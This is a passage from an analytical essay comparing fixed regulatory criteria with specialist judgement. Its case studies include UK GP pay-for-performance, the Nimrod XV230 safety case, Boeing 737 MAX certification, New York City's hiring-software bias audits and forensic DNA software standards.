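| Norwegian surgery | Took part in a trial | Departments adopted in random order | Complications from 19.9 to 11.5 per cent |

The surgical checklist probably helps where staff use it properly, though probably by less than the eight-hospital study suggested. None of these studies found that patients did worse. But the Ontario result matters most for a regulator, because it is much easier to order hospitals to report checklist use than to make surgeons take part in a conversation.

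### Paying family doctors to meet targets

Introduced in April 2004, the Quality and Outcomes Framework went further than a checklist by paying British general practices (family doctors' surgeries) according to their scores on 146 indicators. A practice earned points, for instance, for the share of its patients with high blood pressure whose latest reading was 150/90 or below. The scheme could provide around a quarter of a practice's income.

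Doctors could leave a patient out of the count if a target was unsuitable, for example because the patient was dying or refused treatment. This "exception reporting" resembles the inspector's power to override a score, and gave them an obvious opportunity to cheat. *Pay-for-Performance Programs in Family Practices in the United Kingdom* (Doran et al., 2006) found little sign that most did. The typical practice excluded about 6 per cent of patients in the first year, and only about 1 per cent of practices excluded more than 15 per cent. The typical practice met its clinical targets for 83 per cent of the remaining patients.

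Care was already getting better before 2004, so these high scores do not show that the payments improved it. *Effects of Pay for Performance on the Quality of Primary Care in England* (Campbell et al., 2009) followed 42 practices from 1998 to 2007. After the scheme began, care for asthma and diabetes improved faster than before, but care for heart disease did not. By 2007 improvement had slowed for all three conditions. Patients also found it harder to see their usual doctor. That may matter for specialist judgement, since a doctor who has known a patient for years can notice changes that a stranger would miss.

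The scheme also seems to have drawn some attention away from work it did not reward. *Effect of financial incentives on incentivised and non-incentivised clinical activities* (Doran and colleagues, 2011) compared 23 rewarded activities with 19 unrewarded ones in 148 practices. Performance on the rewarded activities rose above its earlier trend in the first year. Performance on the unrewarded activities kept to its trend at first but had fallen significantly below it by 2006–07. The researchers described the harm as small.

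Any effect on patients' health is harder to find. *Effect of pay for performance on the management and outcomes of hypertension in the United Kingdom* (Serumaga and colleagues, 2011) examined the records of about 470,000 patients with high blood pressure and found no change in treatment, strokes, heart attacks or deaths attributable to the scheme. *Long-term evidence for the effect of pay-for-performance in primary care on mortality in the UK* (Ryan and colleagues, 2016) compared British death rates with those of similar countries. Deaths from the conditions the scheme targeted fell by about four more per 100,000 people than expected, but the difference could have been due to chance.

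McDonald, Harrison and colleagues (2007) spent five months observing two English practices and interviewed 29 of their staff for *Impact of financial incentives on clinical autonomy and internal motivation in primary care*. Computer templates prompted staff to collect the data required by the financial incentive scheme. Some clinicians became "chasers" who monitored a set of targets, and others were "chased" to meet them. Discontent was greater in the practice that monitored its staff more closely.

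Even so, most of the doctors did not question the targets or see them as a threat to their autonomy. Nurses worried more about changes to their work but also valued their new responsibility for particular diseases. The division between chasers and chased is a small version of the split within medicine that Freidson predicted, though here some nurses joined the chasers.

The doctors' lack of complaint has at least two possible explanations. The early targets largely reflected treatment that doctors already believed in, so the scheme may have taken away little that they wanted to keep. Or they may have come to think of good practice as whatever was on the template, as Power's model would predict. Five months of evidence from two practices cannot settle this, but the withdrawal of the payments provided a further test. If the targets had become part of the doctors' own idea of good care, the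 work should have continued without the money.

### When the targets went away

*Withdrawing performance indicators* (Kontopantelis et al., 2014) found that performance stayed generally stable after the scheme's first withdrawals, which removed several indicators between 2006 and 2012. However, other indicators often still rewarded the same work indirectly. For instance, a practice cannot show that it has controlled a patient's blood pressure without measuring it.

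A larger withdrawal of incentive payments in England in 2014 had a different result. Minchin and colleagues (2018), in *Quality of Care in the United Kingdom after Removal of Financial Incentives*, studied 12 indicators that lost their payments and six that kept them, using records from 2,819 practices. Recorded performance fell immediately on all 12 and changed little on the other six. The biggest fall, 62 percentage points, was in lifestyle advice to patients with high blood pressure.

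Doctors may have gone on giving much of this advice without recording it. Some of the advice they recorded earlier may have been only a sentence as the patient was leaving. Laboratory tests are more informative because the results usually enter the record automatically. Thyroid tests for patients with an underactive thyroid fell by 12 points, so some of the decline in care was probably real.

Scotland abolished the whole scheme in April 2016. Practices there now review their own quality in local groups, which relies much more on professional judgement. *Estimated impact from the withdrawal of primary care financial incentives on selected indicators of quality of care in Scotland* (Morales et al., 2023) compared Scotland with England, which had kept the payments. Three years after abolition, Scotland had fallen behind on 10 of 16 indicators. The gap was 40 percentage points for care plans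 for people with serious mental illness, 23 for foot checks for people with diabetes, and 14 for controlling high blood pressure.

These results count against the view that care recovers once doctors regain their discretion. They are also hard to interpret, because a patient whose blood pressure nobody recorded counts as a failure even if it was normal. The study did not measure strokes or deaths. Scottish doctors may have used the time they saved for something more valuable that no indicator measured, but nobody has shown that they did.

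England kept the scheme but reduced it. For 2025–26 the National Health Service dropped 32 of the scheme's 76 remaining indicators and moved much of the money to targets for preventing heart disease and strokes. Wales had replaced the scheme with its own framework in 2019.

### When formulas beat experts

Checklists and targets set out what clinicians should do. Psychologists have also compared clinicians' predictions with those of formulas. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies from medicine and psychology in which experts and formulas predicted the same kind of outcome, such as whether a patient had a disease or an offender would reoffend.

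On average, the formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate than the experts. The formulas were clearly better in 63 studies, the experts in eight, and the two were about equal in 65. Even more experienced experts did not match the formulas. Experts did relatively worse when they had also interviewed the person, although tacit knowledge ought to help in an interview.

Part of the reason is that a formula always gives a symptom the same weight, while a tired doctor may not. Experts can also give too much weight to a vivid detail. Even in the 65 ties, a regulator has some reason to prefer the formula, because it is usually cheaper.

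*Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1989) reported that clinicians who were free to override a formula generally found too many exceptions and did worse than the formula alone. In the terms used earlier for an inspector's overrides, fewer than half of the clinicians' overrides were right. Some exceptions are clearly justified. The psychologist Paul Meehl, who began this line of research in the 1950s, imagined a formula that predicts whether a man will go to the cinema. An observer who knows the man has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. Site A, with its chemicals under a dripping pipe, was a case of this kind.

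These studies are strong evidence against trusting a specialist merely because she is experienced, but weaker evidence for most regulatory criteria. The formulas they tested had usually been fitted to real outcomes, whereas a committee often writes a safety checklist without testing whether sites with high scores have fewer accidents. Without that test, a fixed pass mark only applies the committee's own judgement more consistently.

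### When to trust an expert's intuition

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, while Gary Klein studied fire commanders and other experts whose intuitions often seemed excellent. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they set out to find where they disagreed and concluded that each had been right about a different kind of work.

They proposed two conditions for trusting intuition. The environment must be regular enough to contain reliable cues, and the expert must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Some nurses who care for premature babies can recognise an infection before the blood test confirms it. They see many babies, the early signs are fairly consistent, and the test soon shows whether they were right. People who pick shares or forecast distant political events lack such cues, however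 experienced they are.

Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who was famous for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He felt their tongues to make his diagnosis, and infected them because he did not wash his hands between patients. He grew more confident each time a prediction came true. Kahneman and Klein warn that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to accuracy.

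In intensive care, a doctor who inserts a catheter seldom sees the infection, which may appear days later when someone else is on duty. A senior nurse in one of the six English units where the programme made a difference recalled that staff had not thought they had much of a problem until they compared their rates and found them "far worse than any of us ever realized". The staff were skilled but had not been counting infections, and measurement gave them the feedback their judgement had lacked. In this way, fixed criteria can improve a skill as well as constrain it.

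Social workers under the seven-day deadline were in a worse position, because once they closed a case they might never learn what happened to the child unless somebody referred her again. On Kahneman and Klein's account, long experience of this kind of work would not be enough to make a social worker's intuition reliable.

### Rare disasters

Before the programme, the Michigan units reported 695 infections a year, enough to show within months whether a new procedure was working. Railway collisions, sinking ships and explosions at chemical plants are much rarer, and a specialist may go her whole career without seeing one.

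A long safe record says less than it seems to. Suppose the chance of a disaster at a site is *p* each year, independently of other years. The chance of *n* years without one is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To find the highest risk that such a record leaves plausible at the 95 per cent level, set this equal to 0.05:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *n* is large

For an engineer with 30 years at one site and no disaster, *p* is about 3/30, or 10 per cent a year. She cannot tell from her experience alone whether the site is very safe or will probably have a disaster within the next decade. If she has been taking a dangerous shortcut, she may have concluded from 30 quiet years that it is safe.

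A formula has the same difficulty. If one site in 10,000 has a disaster each year, a regulator that oversees 1,000 sites will see about one disaster every ten years. A statistician who needed 50 disasters to work out which features of a site predict them would have to wait about 500 years, by which time the sites would have changed beyond recognition. Grove and colleagues' results come from fields with plenty of outcomes, so they do not show whether a checklist for rare disasters would do better or worse than a specialist.

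The usual answer is to study more common events, such as near misses or minor injuries. This works only if these have the same causes as the rare ones. On Norwegian passenger ships, personal injuries fell while groundings and collisions increased, so a regulator that judged the ships' safety by injuries would have drawn the wrong conclusion. Another option is simulators, which give operators practice and prompt feedback on emergencies they have never met, but only on those the designers thought to include.

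Engineers can also calculate the risk of a disaster from the failure rates of parts, which break often enough to count. Suppose a plant loses cooling only if both of its pumps fail, and each pump has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing cooling is 1 in a million. But if there is also a 1 in 10,000 chance that year of a flood that would stop both pumps, the true risk is about 100 times higher. Engineers would not find this in the pumps' failure records. An engineer who has noticed that both pumps stand in the same basement can point out the risk without ever having seen a flood, and her colleagues can check the basement themselves instead of trusting her intuition.

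## Aircraft safety: the Nimrod safety case and the Boeing 737 MAX

Some regulators require companies to put checkable reasons, like the engineer's point about the two pumps, into a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Others let specialists inside a company approve its designs on the regulator's behalf. Either approach should find hazards that a checklist would miss, because someone must think about the system itself. The British military's Nimrod aircraft had a safety case, and Boeing's own engineers approved much of the 737 MAX. A fire on a Nimrod in 2006 and two crashes of the MAX in 2018 and 2019 killed 360 people in all.

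### How a safety case works

A safety case begins with a claim, such as that a fire in one compartment will not destroy the aircraft. Engineers divide the claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough to test. For a hypothetical compartment containing fuel pipes and a very hot duct, they might arrive at three such claims.

| Smaller claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Fuel will not leak into the compartment | Leak records; inspections of the pipe couplings |
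| Leaked fuel will not touch anything hot enough to ignite it | Temperature measurements; inspections of the duct's insulation |
| The crew can put out a fire | Tests of the extinguishers |

The argument is the reasoning by which these claims support the main one. Any one of them would be enough if it were certain, but none is, so the engineers also have to show that no single event, such as a burst duct that damages both the pipes and its own insulation, would make several of them false at once.

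Engineers list the hazards they find in a hazard log, with the severity and likelihood of each and the measures that control it. A hazard stays open until somebody has assessed it and decided that those measures are good enough. The Health Foundation, a British charity that reviewed safety cases in six industries, found that companies typically use them to argue that they have identified all the risks, control them and keep checking that the controls work. But nobody can prove that a list of hazards is complete.

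A safety case makes specialists explain their judgement, so that other people can challenge it. According to guidance from Britain's Ministry of Defence (MOD), written reasons also remain available after staff move on, and courts give them more weight than verbal testimony. The method is common in hazardous industries, and researchers have proposed it for frontier AI.

But an auditor can confirm that a safety case exists without being able to judge it, as with a hazard analysis. So a regulator that requires safety cases also creates a generic criterion, which a company can meet with a bad argument.

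### The Nimrod fire

The Nimrod was a reconnaissance aircraft based on the Comet airliner. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in the air. It exploded about six minutes after the first fire warning, and all 14 people on board died.

The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to examine the wider causes, and he published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009 after a two-year inquiry. In its executive summary, reproduced as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, he concluded that fuel had probably overflowed during refuelling and caught fire on a hot duct. The manufacturers had created the danger in three steps. They fitted one duct in about 1969, connected a second to it in about 1979, and installed permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989. The compartment where the fire started had no system for putting out fires, and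 the crew could not reach it.

New regulations in September 2002 made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft. Work on the Nimrod safety case lasted from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to the review, as quoted in the *London Review of Books*.

BAE Systems, the successor to the original manufacturers, did most of the work on the safety case. It left 40 per cent of the hazards open and 30 per cent unclassified. The fire risk from the duct, Hazard H73 in the log, was both. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished the work, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open or unclassified.

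Two other organisations could have noticed the problems with BAE Systems' work. QinetiQ, the defence technology company acting as independent adviser, sent someone who had not been adequately briefed to the critical meeting, and later signed off the work without having read any of BAE Systems' reports. The MOD's project team, which was the customer, gave management of the task to a relatively junior person and signed off the reports without reading them carefully. The team then dealt with the remaining hazards itself and classed H73 as "tolerable".

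### Why nobody looked harder

Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Like the engineer's 30 quiet years at one site, that record is weak evidence of safety. The permanent refuelling equipment dated only from about 1989, so in 2004 the fleet had about 15 years' experience with it, too little to rule out a risk of about 20 per cent a year. The aircraft were also older by then, and the RAF was using them more heavily.

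Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss. Munro's warning about hindsight applies to Haddon-Cave too, but his conclusion is more convincing than most because the danger was already in the hazard log, as H73, and nobody had properly assessed it.

A crude generic criterion, such as refusing to sign off any safety case with open hazards, might have helped the MOD here, because a clerk could have counted the open hazards and sent the safety case back. But the project team could still have met that criterion by labelling H73 "tolerable", as it eventually did, and someone who understood the duct would have had to challenge the label.

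In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave said that nobody at RAF Kinloss, where the Nimrod fleet was based, had helped with the safety case, and very few there knew it existed. His earlier speech, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013), described a "triumph of generalists over specialists" at the MOD. Decisions had moved away from people with working knowledge of the aircraft, and the organisation undervalued engineering skill. This suggests that engineers lost standing, although the 2013 speech gives no figures for their rank, pay or numbers.

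### Paper safety and the proposed reforms

Haddon-Cave listed a dozen shortcomings of military safety cases in general, not just the Nimrod's. The documents were long and repetitive in format, and the consultants who wrote them had sometimes never seen the aircraft. They gave minor hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and auditors checked the process rather than the substance.

He found similar complaints in the public inquiry into the 1999 rail collision at Ladbroke Grove in London. A former railway inspector told the inquiry that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. The inspector thought this might be partly because the auditors lacked skill. A senior inspector said that using outside consultants to write safety cases was "completely ineffective". Norwegian shipowners had a comparable experience when they bought procedures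 their crews had not helped to write.

One difficulty is that whoever writes a safety case sets out to show that the system is safe, which encourages them to look for supporting evidence. Haddon-Cave cites Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York, who argued that a good safety case needs one person to develop the argument and another with the skill to attack it. Kelly thought the critic was too often missing. He also warned that elaborate coloured diagrams of the argument make people overconfident.

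Haddon-Cave still considered safety cases invaluable, but wanted to rename them "Risk Cases" so that nobody would start by assuming the aircraft was safe. The military would write them itself, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. Each type of aircraft would have a single concise Risk Case, backed by one register of risks. The military would have to show that the risks were as low as reasonably practicable, not that the aircraft was safe.

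These reforms would probably have brought the Kinloss engineers' knowledge into the process. Moving the work in-house would not have been enough by itself, since the MOD's own team classed H73 as tolerable. Haddon-Cave also called for an independent airworthiness authority, and the MOD set up the Military Aviation Authority. The government accepted nearly all of his 84 recommendations.

It is less clear how much even well-written safety cases improve safety. Sujan and colleagues (2016) cite studies that found a lack of evidence that safety cases are effective as a regulatory tool, and *Safety Cases* (Habli and colleagues, 2020) still treats the question as open. Accident reports cannot settle it, because they leave out the safety cases that worked.

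### Judging the people instead of the aircraft

In the United States, an airliner needs a type certificate, the government's approval of its design. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegates much of the certification work to manufacturers. Boeing selected engineers from its own staff to examine designs and test results and decide, on the FAA's behalf, whether the designs complied with the regulations. An FAA office in Seattle kept some decisions and supervised the rest. Most aviation authorities delegate in some form because it gives them access to expertise they lack.

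The sociologist John Downer thinks regulators have little choice but to delegate. In *Watching the Watchmaker* (2009) and *Trust and technology*, he argues that regulators of advanced technologies face an inevitable barrier to understanding them. Judging a design takes tacit knowledge, and the people who built the aircraft have most of it. The FAA therefore delegates the technical questions and regulates at a distance, by judging whether the people who answer them deserve its trust.

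This account treats specialists' knowledge as a reason to rely on them, whereas the engineers Porter describes adopted fixed rules because outsiders distrusted their judgement. It also implies that a regulator should care a great deal about the conditions in which specialists work, because even an honest and capable engineer is a poor guide to a design if her manager can punish her for an unwelcome answer.

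The barrier may be less absolute than Downer suggests. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) describes how, after the MAX crashes, the agency assembled independent experts in aircraft safety, systems and flight testing to evaluate the redesigned flight-control software. But they had one system to examine and knew it was dangerous. A regulator would not have the resources to examine every part of every new aircraft in the same way.

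Airliners also have an advantage over rarer technologies, since millions of flights reveal faults that a paper assessment might miss. Downer's *The Aviation Paradox* (2016) returns to this contrast, asking why people can "know" jetliners but not nuclear reactors. A new version of an old airliner benefits from that experience only where the two are alike.

### The sensor that nobody had changed

The 737 MAX was the fourth generation of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967. It had new engines and new software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS adjusted the tail to push the nose down when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wings met the air, became too high. A false reading from an angle-of-attack sensor could trigger MCAS when the angle was not too high.

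A Lion Air MAX crashed shortly after leaving Jakarta on 29 October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. The accidents killed 189 and 157 people, as JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) reports.

The FAA asked an international team to examine how it had certified the 737 MAX's flight controls. Christopher Hart, a former head of the US accident investigation board, led 28 members from the FAA, NASA and the aviation authorities of nine other countries or regions. They had about five months, and published their findings in the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019).

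The team examined the Changed Product Rule, which sets the requirements for a new version of an existing aircraft. The manufacturer must assess whatever it has changed and any area the change affects, but it need not reassess the rest. This saves a great deal of repeated work on parts that have flown safely for years.

MCAS was a change, so Boeing had to assess it. Boeing had kept the angle-of-attack sensors from the previous 737, and although they affected MCAS, MCAS did not affect how they worked. The team concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rule, but that the rule did not deal adequately with how systems interact. The team recommended that manufacturers also assess "areas affecting a change".

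This is a clear case of displacement. An engineer free to choose where to begin might well have started with what happens when MCAS receives a false reading, but the rule directed attention elsewhere. Guidance on when a modified aircraft needs its own certificate had a similar gap, because it concentrated on large structural changes and did not treat new software or a new role for the pilots as substantial.

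Boeing also presented its evidence to the FAA one change and one regulation at a time. The documents it submitted contained no evaluation of MCAS as a complete function. Boeing had first designed MCAS for certain high-speed turns, then adapted it to low speeds and made it much more forceful, without consistently updating the safety analyses. Some Boeing engineers described their work to the team as meeting individual requirements, and did not necessarily understand the safety reasons behind them. That might be a sign of declining skill, but the team had no earlier group of engineers to compare them with.

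The Joint Authorities Technical Review also contains the best defence of this system. In the years before the review, airliners worldwide had about one fatal crash in every 2.5 to 3 million flights, and only one passenger had died on a US airline in more than ten years. Two crashes do not show that certifying aircraft against detailed requirements usually fails, but they do show that engineers can meet the requirements and still produce a dangerous aircraft. This becomes more likely as systems interact in more ways.

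### How pilots were expected to respond

Engineers decide how thoroughly to test a system after considering how bad a failure would be, which depends partly on how the pilots respond. Boeing relied on a statement in FAA guidance that a pilot who feels heavy forces on the controls will take "immediate action" to reduce them, for instance by adjusting the trim, which balances the aircraft. Boeing had used the same assumption for other models.

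The crews in the two accidents did not respond as Boeing had assumed. They faced several alarms at once, and the team questioned whether the standard allowed for this or for the shock of an unexpected failure. Boeing and the FAA had not planned any tests of how pilots would cope with MCAS in particular. Information about MCAS was also removed from the draft operating manual during certification. As a result, the FAA group responsible for pilot training did not fully understand what the software did, and pilots were unlikely to know about it.

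The estimated risk of a crash can depend heavily on such an assumption. Suppose, for illustration, that a fault occurs once in every million flights. If one crew in 100 fails to recover, the fault will cause one crash in every 100 million flights. If half of all crews fail, it will cause one in every 2 million, which is worse than the worldwide crash rate for all causes combined.

The assumption had been reasonable for simpler aircraft, and a standard figure stops each manufacturer from choosing its own to suit its design. But the assumption also let engineers estimate the danger of MCAS without finding out how pilots would react. A specialist in human factors, the study of how people use machines, might have asked for a simulator test, but the FAA had very few such specialists on its certification staff.

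### Pressure on the specialists

Boeing's delegated engineers had the technical knowledge that Downer describes, but they worked for the company whose aircraft they were approving. The Joint Authorities Technical Review reports signs of "undue pressures" on them during the MAX programme, but does not say how many were affected. Its members wanted the engineers to be able to speak to the FAA without fear of punishment. Security Management's *U.S. House Committee Releases Report on Boeing's 737 MAX* lists production pressures first among the five themes of a later congressional investigation.

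The FAA was poorly placed to notice because its Seattle office had too few specialists, and some of its engineers had limited experience of key technical aspects of the MAX. The FAA also knew too little about MCAS to assess independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate. The team did not object to the amount of work the FAA had delegated, provided the FAA supervised it properly.

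The US House of Representatives' transportation committee finished an 18-month investigation in September 2020. *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) summarises its conclusion that Boeing's engineers had made faulty technical assumptions, its managers had not been open about them, and the FAA's oversight had been "grossly insufficient". The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the report, but much of its criticism agrees with the international team's.

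The full report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), also describes cases in which FAA managers overruled the agency's own specialists and sided with Boeing. On the MAX, they overruled specialists who worried that fragments from a broken engine could cut the rudder control cables. This dispute had nothing to do with either crash, but it is direct evidence about standing, because the specialists knew enough to object but lacked the authority to make managers act on their objection.

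### Criteria, dependence or both

If a specialist with no ties to the company or agency would probably have made the same mistake under the same rules, the criteria were at fault. Otherwise, the likelier cause is that the real specialists depended on an employer.

| Failure | Main source | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody assessed the old sensors together with MCAS | Generic criteria | The rule covered changes and the areas they affected |
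| Boeing assumed that pilots would react at once | Generic criteria | FAA guidance supplied the assumption |
| Boeing's delegated engineers came under pressure | Dependence | Boeing employed them |
| FAA managers overruled specialists | Dependence | The managers had the final decision |
| Safety analyses did not keep up with changes to MCAS | Both | The process had too few points for reviewing changes, and the FAA relied on Boeing to report them |
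| The MOD accepted an unfinished Nimrod safety case | Both | A document met the requirement, and the contractor concealed how much was missing |

These judgements are rough. An independent specialist, for instance, might have questioned the assumption about pilots even though the guidance allowed it. The belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" does not fit the table, because people can become complacent even without criteria or pressure from an employer.

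### The 2020 reform law

Congress responded to the crashes with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The law gave the FAA power to approve the individual engineers who act on its behalf and introduced penalties for company supervisors who interfere with their work. These measures deal directly with the pressure on Boeing's engineers, although Boeing still pays their salaries.

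The law also requires large aircraft manufacturers to have safety management systems. A 2024 FAA rule put this into effect and gave existing manufacturers until 2027 to comply, so in 2026 it is too early to judge the results. Members of the international team had suggested such a system as one way of making a manufacturer's safety engineers independent of its designers. An auditor will still have to judge whether those engineers can stop a bad design. The team members also wanted the FAA to employ enough experienced engineers that it would never have to delegate a decision because nobody on its staff could make it.

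## Standardised audits of hiring software and DNA-analysis software

Aviation regulators wrote their criteria after decades of flights and accident investigations. Algorithm auditors have much less experience to draw on, but two sets of fixed criteria are already in use in the United States. New York City requires employers to have some hiring software audited for bias, and a national standard covers how crime laboratories test software that interprets DNA. Researchers who read the published audits complained mainly that the criteria were too loose rather than too rigid.

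### What New York's bias audit calculates

New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. The law covers software that plays a large part in deciding whom to hire or promote. An employer must have an independent auditor examine the software every year, post a summary of the results on its website, and tell candidates that it uses the software (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026).

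The audit compares how people of different sexes, races and ethnicities fare. For software that selects applicants, this means working out the share of each group that it selects and dividing by the share for the most successful group:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest group's selection rate

Suppose the software selects 80 of 200 applicants in one group and 30 of 100 in another. The selection rates are 0.40 and 0.30, so the second group's impact ratio is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. For software that scores applicants instead of selecting them, a "scoring rate" replaces the selection rate.

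Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no such threshold, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.75 has complied and may go on using the software.

Anyone with the counts can repeat this calculation. It can reveal patterns that a recruiter reading one application at a time would miss, just as counting infections in intensive care can reveal a problem people didn't know they had. The audit must also cover combinations of sex and race, so it can detect software that treats women and Black applicants reasonably well on average but treats Black women badly.

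But the ratio doesn't measure how well the software predicts job performance. Software that chose applicants at random would have a ratio close to 1 if enough people applied, but it would be useless to the employer. A ratio of 0.75 doesn't prove that software is unfair either, since the applicants in one group might have had more relevant experience. The law also leaves out other kinds of discrimination, such as by age or disability.

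The ratio does not account for chance either. If the software in the example treated both groups alike, a gap at least as large as that between 0.40 and 0.30 would still arise about 9 per cent of the time. If a larger employer's software selects 800 of 2,000 applicants in one group and 330 of 1,000 in another, the ratio is 0.33 / 0.40 = 0.825, which is above the threshold, but a gap at least that large would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 times. The four-fifths rule flags only the first employer's software, although a statistician would have more reason to suspect the second's.

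### Few published audits, and nearly all favourable

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for audits as a job applicant might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found audit reports from 18 of 391 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit. The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so the figures may not hold for other kinds of work.

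These figures do not show how many employers broke the law, because each employer decides whether the law applies to it. The law applies if the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including those reached by people. Two employers could therefore use the same software and only one would need an audit. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Outsiders who find no audit cannot tell whether the employer needed one, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

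Employers have a reason to interpret the law narrowly, because a published audit with a poor ratio could help somebody sue them. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said many hiring tools, perhaps most, fell below that level. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups.

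The published audits therefore probably make hiring software look fairer than it is, though by an unknown amount. Cases are again being selected by their outcome, but here the favourable ones are made public. Employers also left out 20 per cent of the ratios because the group concerned made up less than 2 per cent of the data. The rules allow this because small numbers give unreliable ratios, but most of the omitted results were for indigenous groups.

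The law specifies the arithmetic precisely but is vague about who has to do it, which gives discretion to employers and their lawyers rather than to specialists in measuring bias. Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell whether the law has reduced discrimination, increased it or merely made it harder to monitor.

City officials have also had difficulty enforcing the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which relies on complaints to find violations. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* gives the audit period as July 2023 to June 2025. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the auditors examined 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, whereas the department had found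 one. AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics* reports that the department has since promised to enforce the law more proactively.

One and 17 are far from the consistent results that generic criteria are supposed to produce. The department may have looked less carefully, or the two teams may have read the law differently. However, the 17 are only potential breaches, and they concern whether employers complied with the law, not whether their software was fair.

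### What the auditors have to judge

Hiring auditors have to make decisions that the formula doesn't cover. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules leave them to work out how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) explains how one firm, BABL AI, does this. Lam, Davidovic and their colleagues all work for the firm, which sells audits under the law, so they have an interest in presenting auditing as skilled work. The company being audited does its own testing, and the auditor checks its documents and interviews its staff. Auditors of safety management systems work in much the same way.

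The firm uses 14 criteria. Eight cover the statistical analysis, three cover who in the company is responsible for bias, and three cover whether the company has assessed the risks. The law explicitly requires only the analysis. Lam and colleagues added the rest because they doubted that a company could analyse bias properly without considering how its software might cause it.

In one of their examples, hiring software ranks candidates and shows them to recruiters one page at a time. If recruiters seldom look beyond the first page, an applicant's chances depend heavily on getting onto it. An auditor who knows this can ask whether the impact ratio accounts for page placement, but one who checks only the arithmetic may approve a ratio that misses the bias. The auditor also has to judge whether the company should count an applicant as selected when she gets an interview or only when she gets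 the job.

The arithmetic needs less skill, and it is the kind of routine work that Abbott expected professions to lose. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe software they built to help employers comply with the law. But they also ran into problems that software could not settle, including how reliable the data were and which groups the data covered.

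Lam and colleagues worry that auditors have little reason to use their judgement well. Almost nothing stops an audit firm from making its audits easy to pass to win clients, or an employer from shopping around for a lenient auditor. An audit firm with stricter rules on independence than the law requires may lose business. Auditors also learn mostly on the job, because the field has few training courses.

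Lam and colleagues warn that an audit may change nothing if legal requirements are too broad, and that auditors may simply work through a checklist if the requirements are too restrictive. Neither problem amounts to displacement of specialist judgement in New York, where the law created a market for auditors and there is little sign that it took decisions away from an existing group of specialists.

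### A standard for testing DNA software

Forensic scientists, by contrast, were interpreting DNA long before anybody wrote a standard for their software. A sample from a crime scene may contain DNA from several people, which makes it hard to tell whether a suspect's is among it. Probabilistic genotyping software compares two explanations of the sample and reports a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(DNA evidence | suspect contributed) / P(DNA evidence | suspect did not contribute)

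A likelihood ratio of 1,000 means that the evidence is 1,000 times as probable if the suspect contributed DNA to the sample as it would be if she did not. An analyst has to estimate how many people's DNA is in the sample before running the software, and a wrong estimate can change the ratio greatly.

A laboratory must test the software before using it in criminal cases, partly to find out which samples it can handle. The software may become unreliable when a sample contains DNA from too many people or too little DNA in total. Two federal courts have excluded its findings because the samples fell outside the range that the laboratory had tested. In another case, the judge treated compliance with the relevant standards as a reason to admit the evidence.

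The American Academy of Forensic Sciences' standards board published one of these standards, ASB 018, in 2020. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) compared it with five public reports in which laboratories describe their own tests. Two of the reports came from New York City and the others from Colorado, Maryland and Palm Beach County in Florida. All five concerned STRmix, a program that laboratories have used in more than 690,000 cases worldwide, according to its developers.

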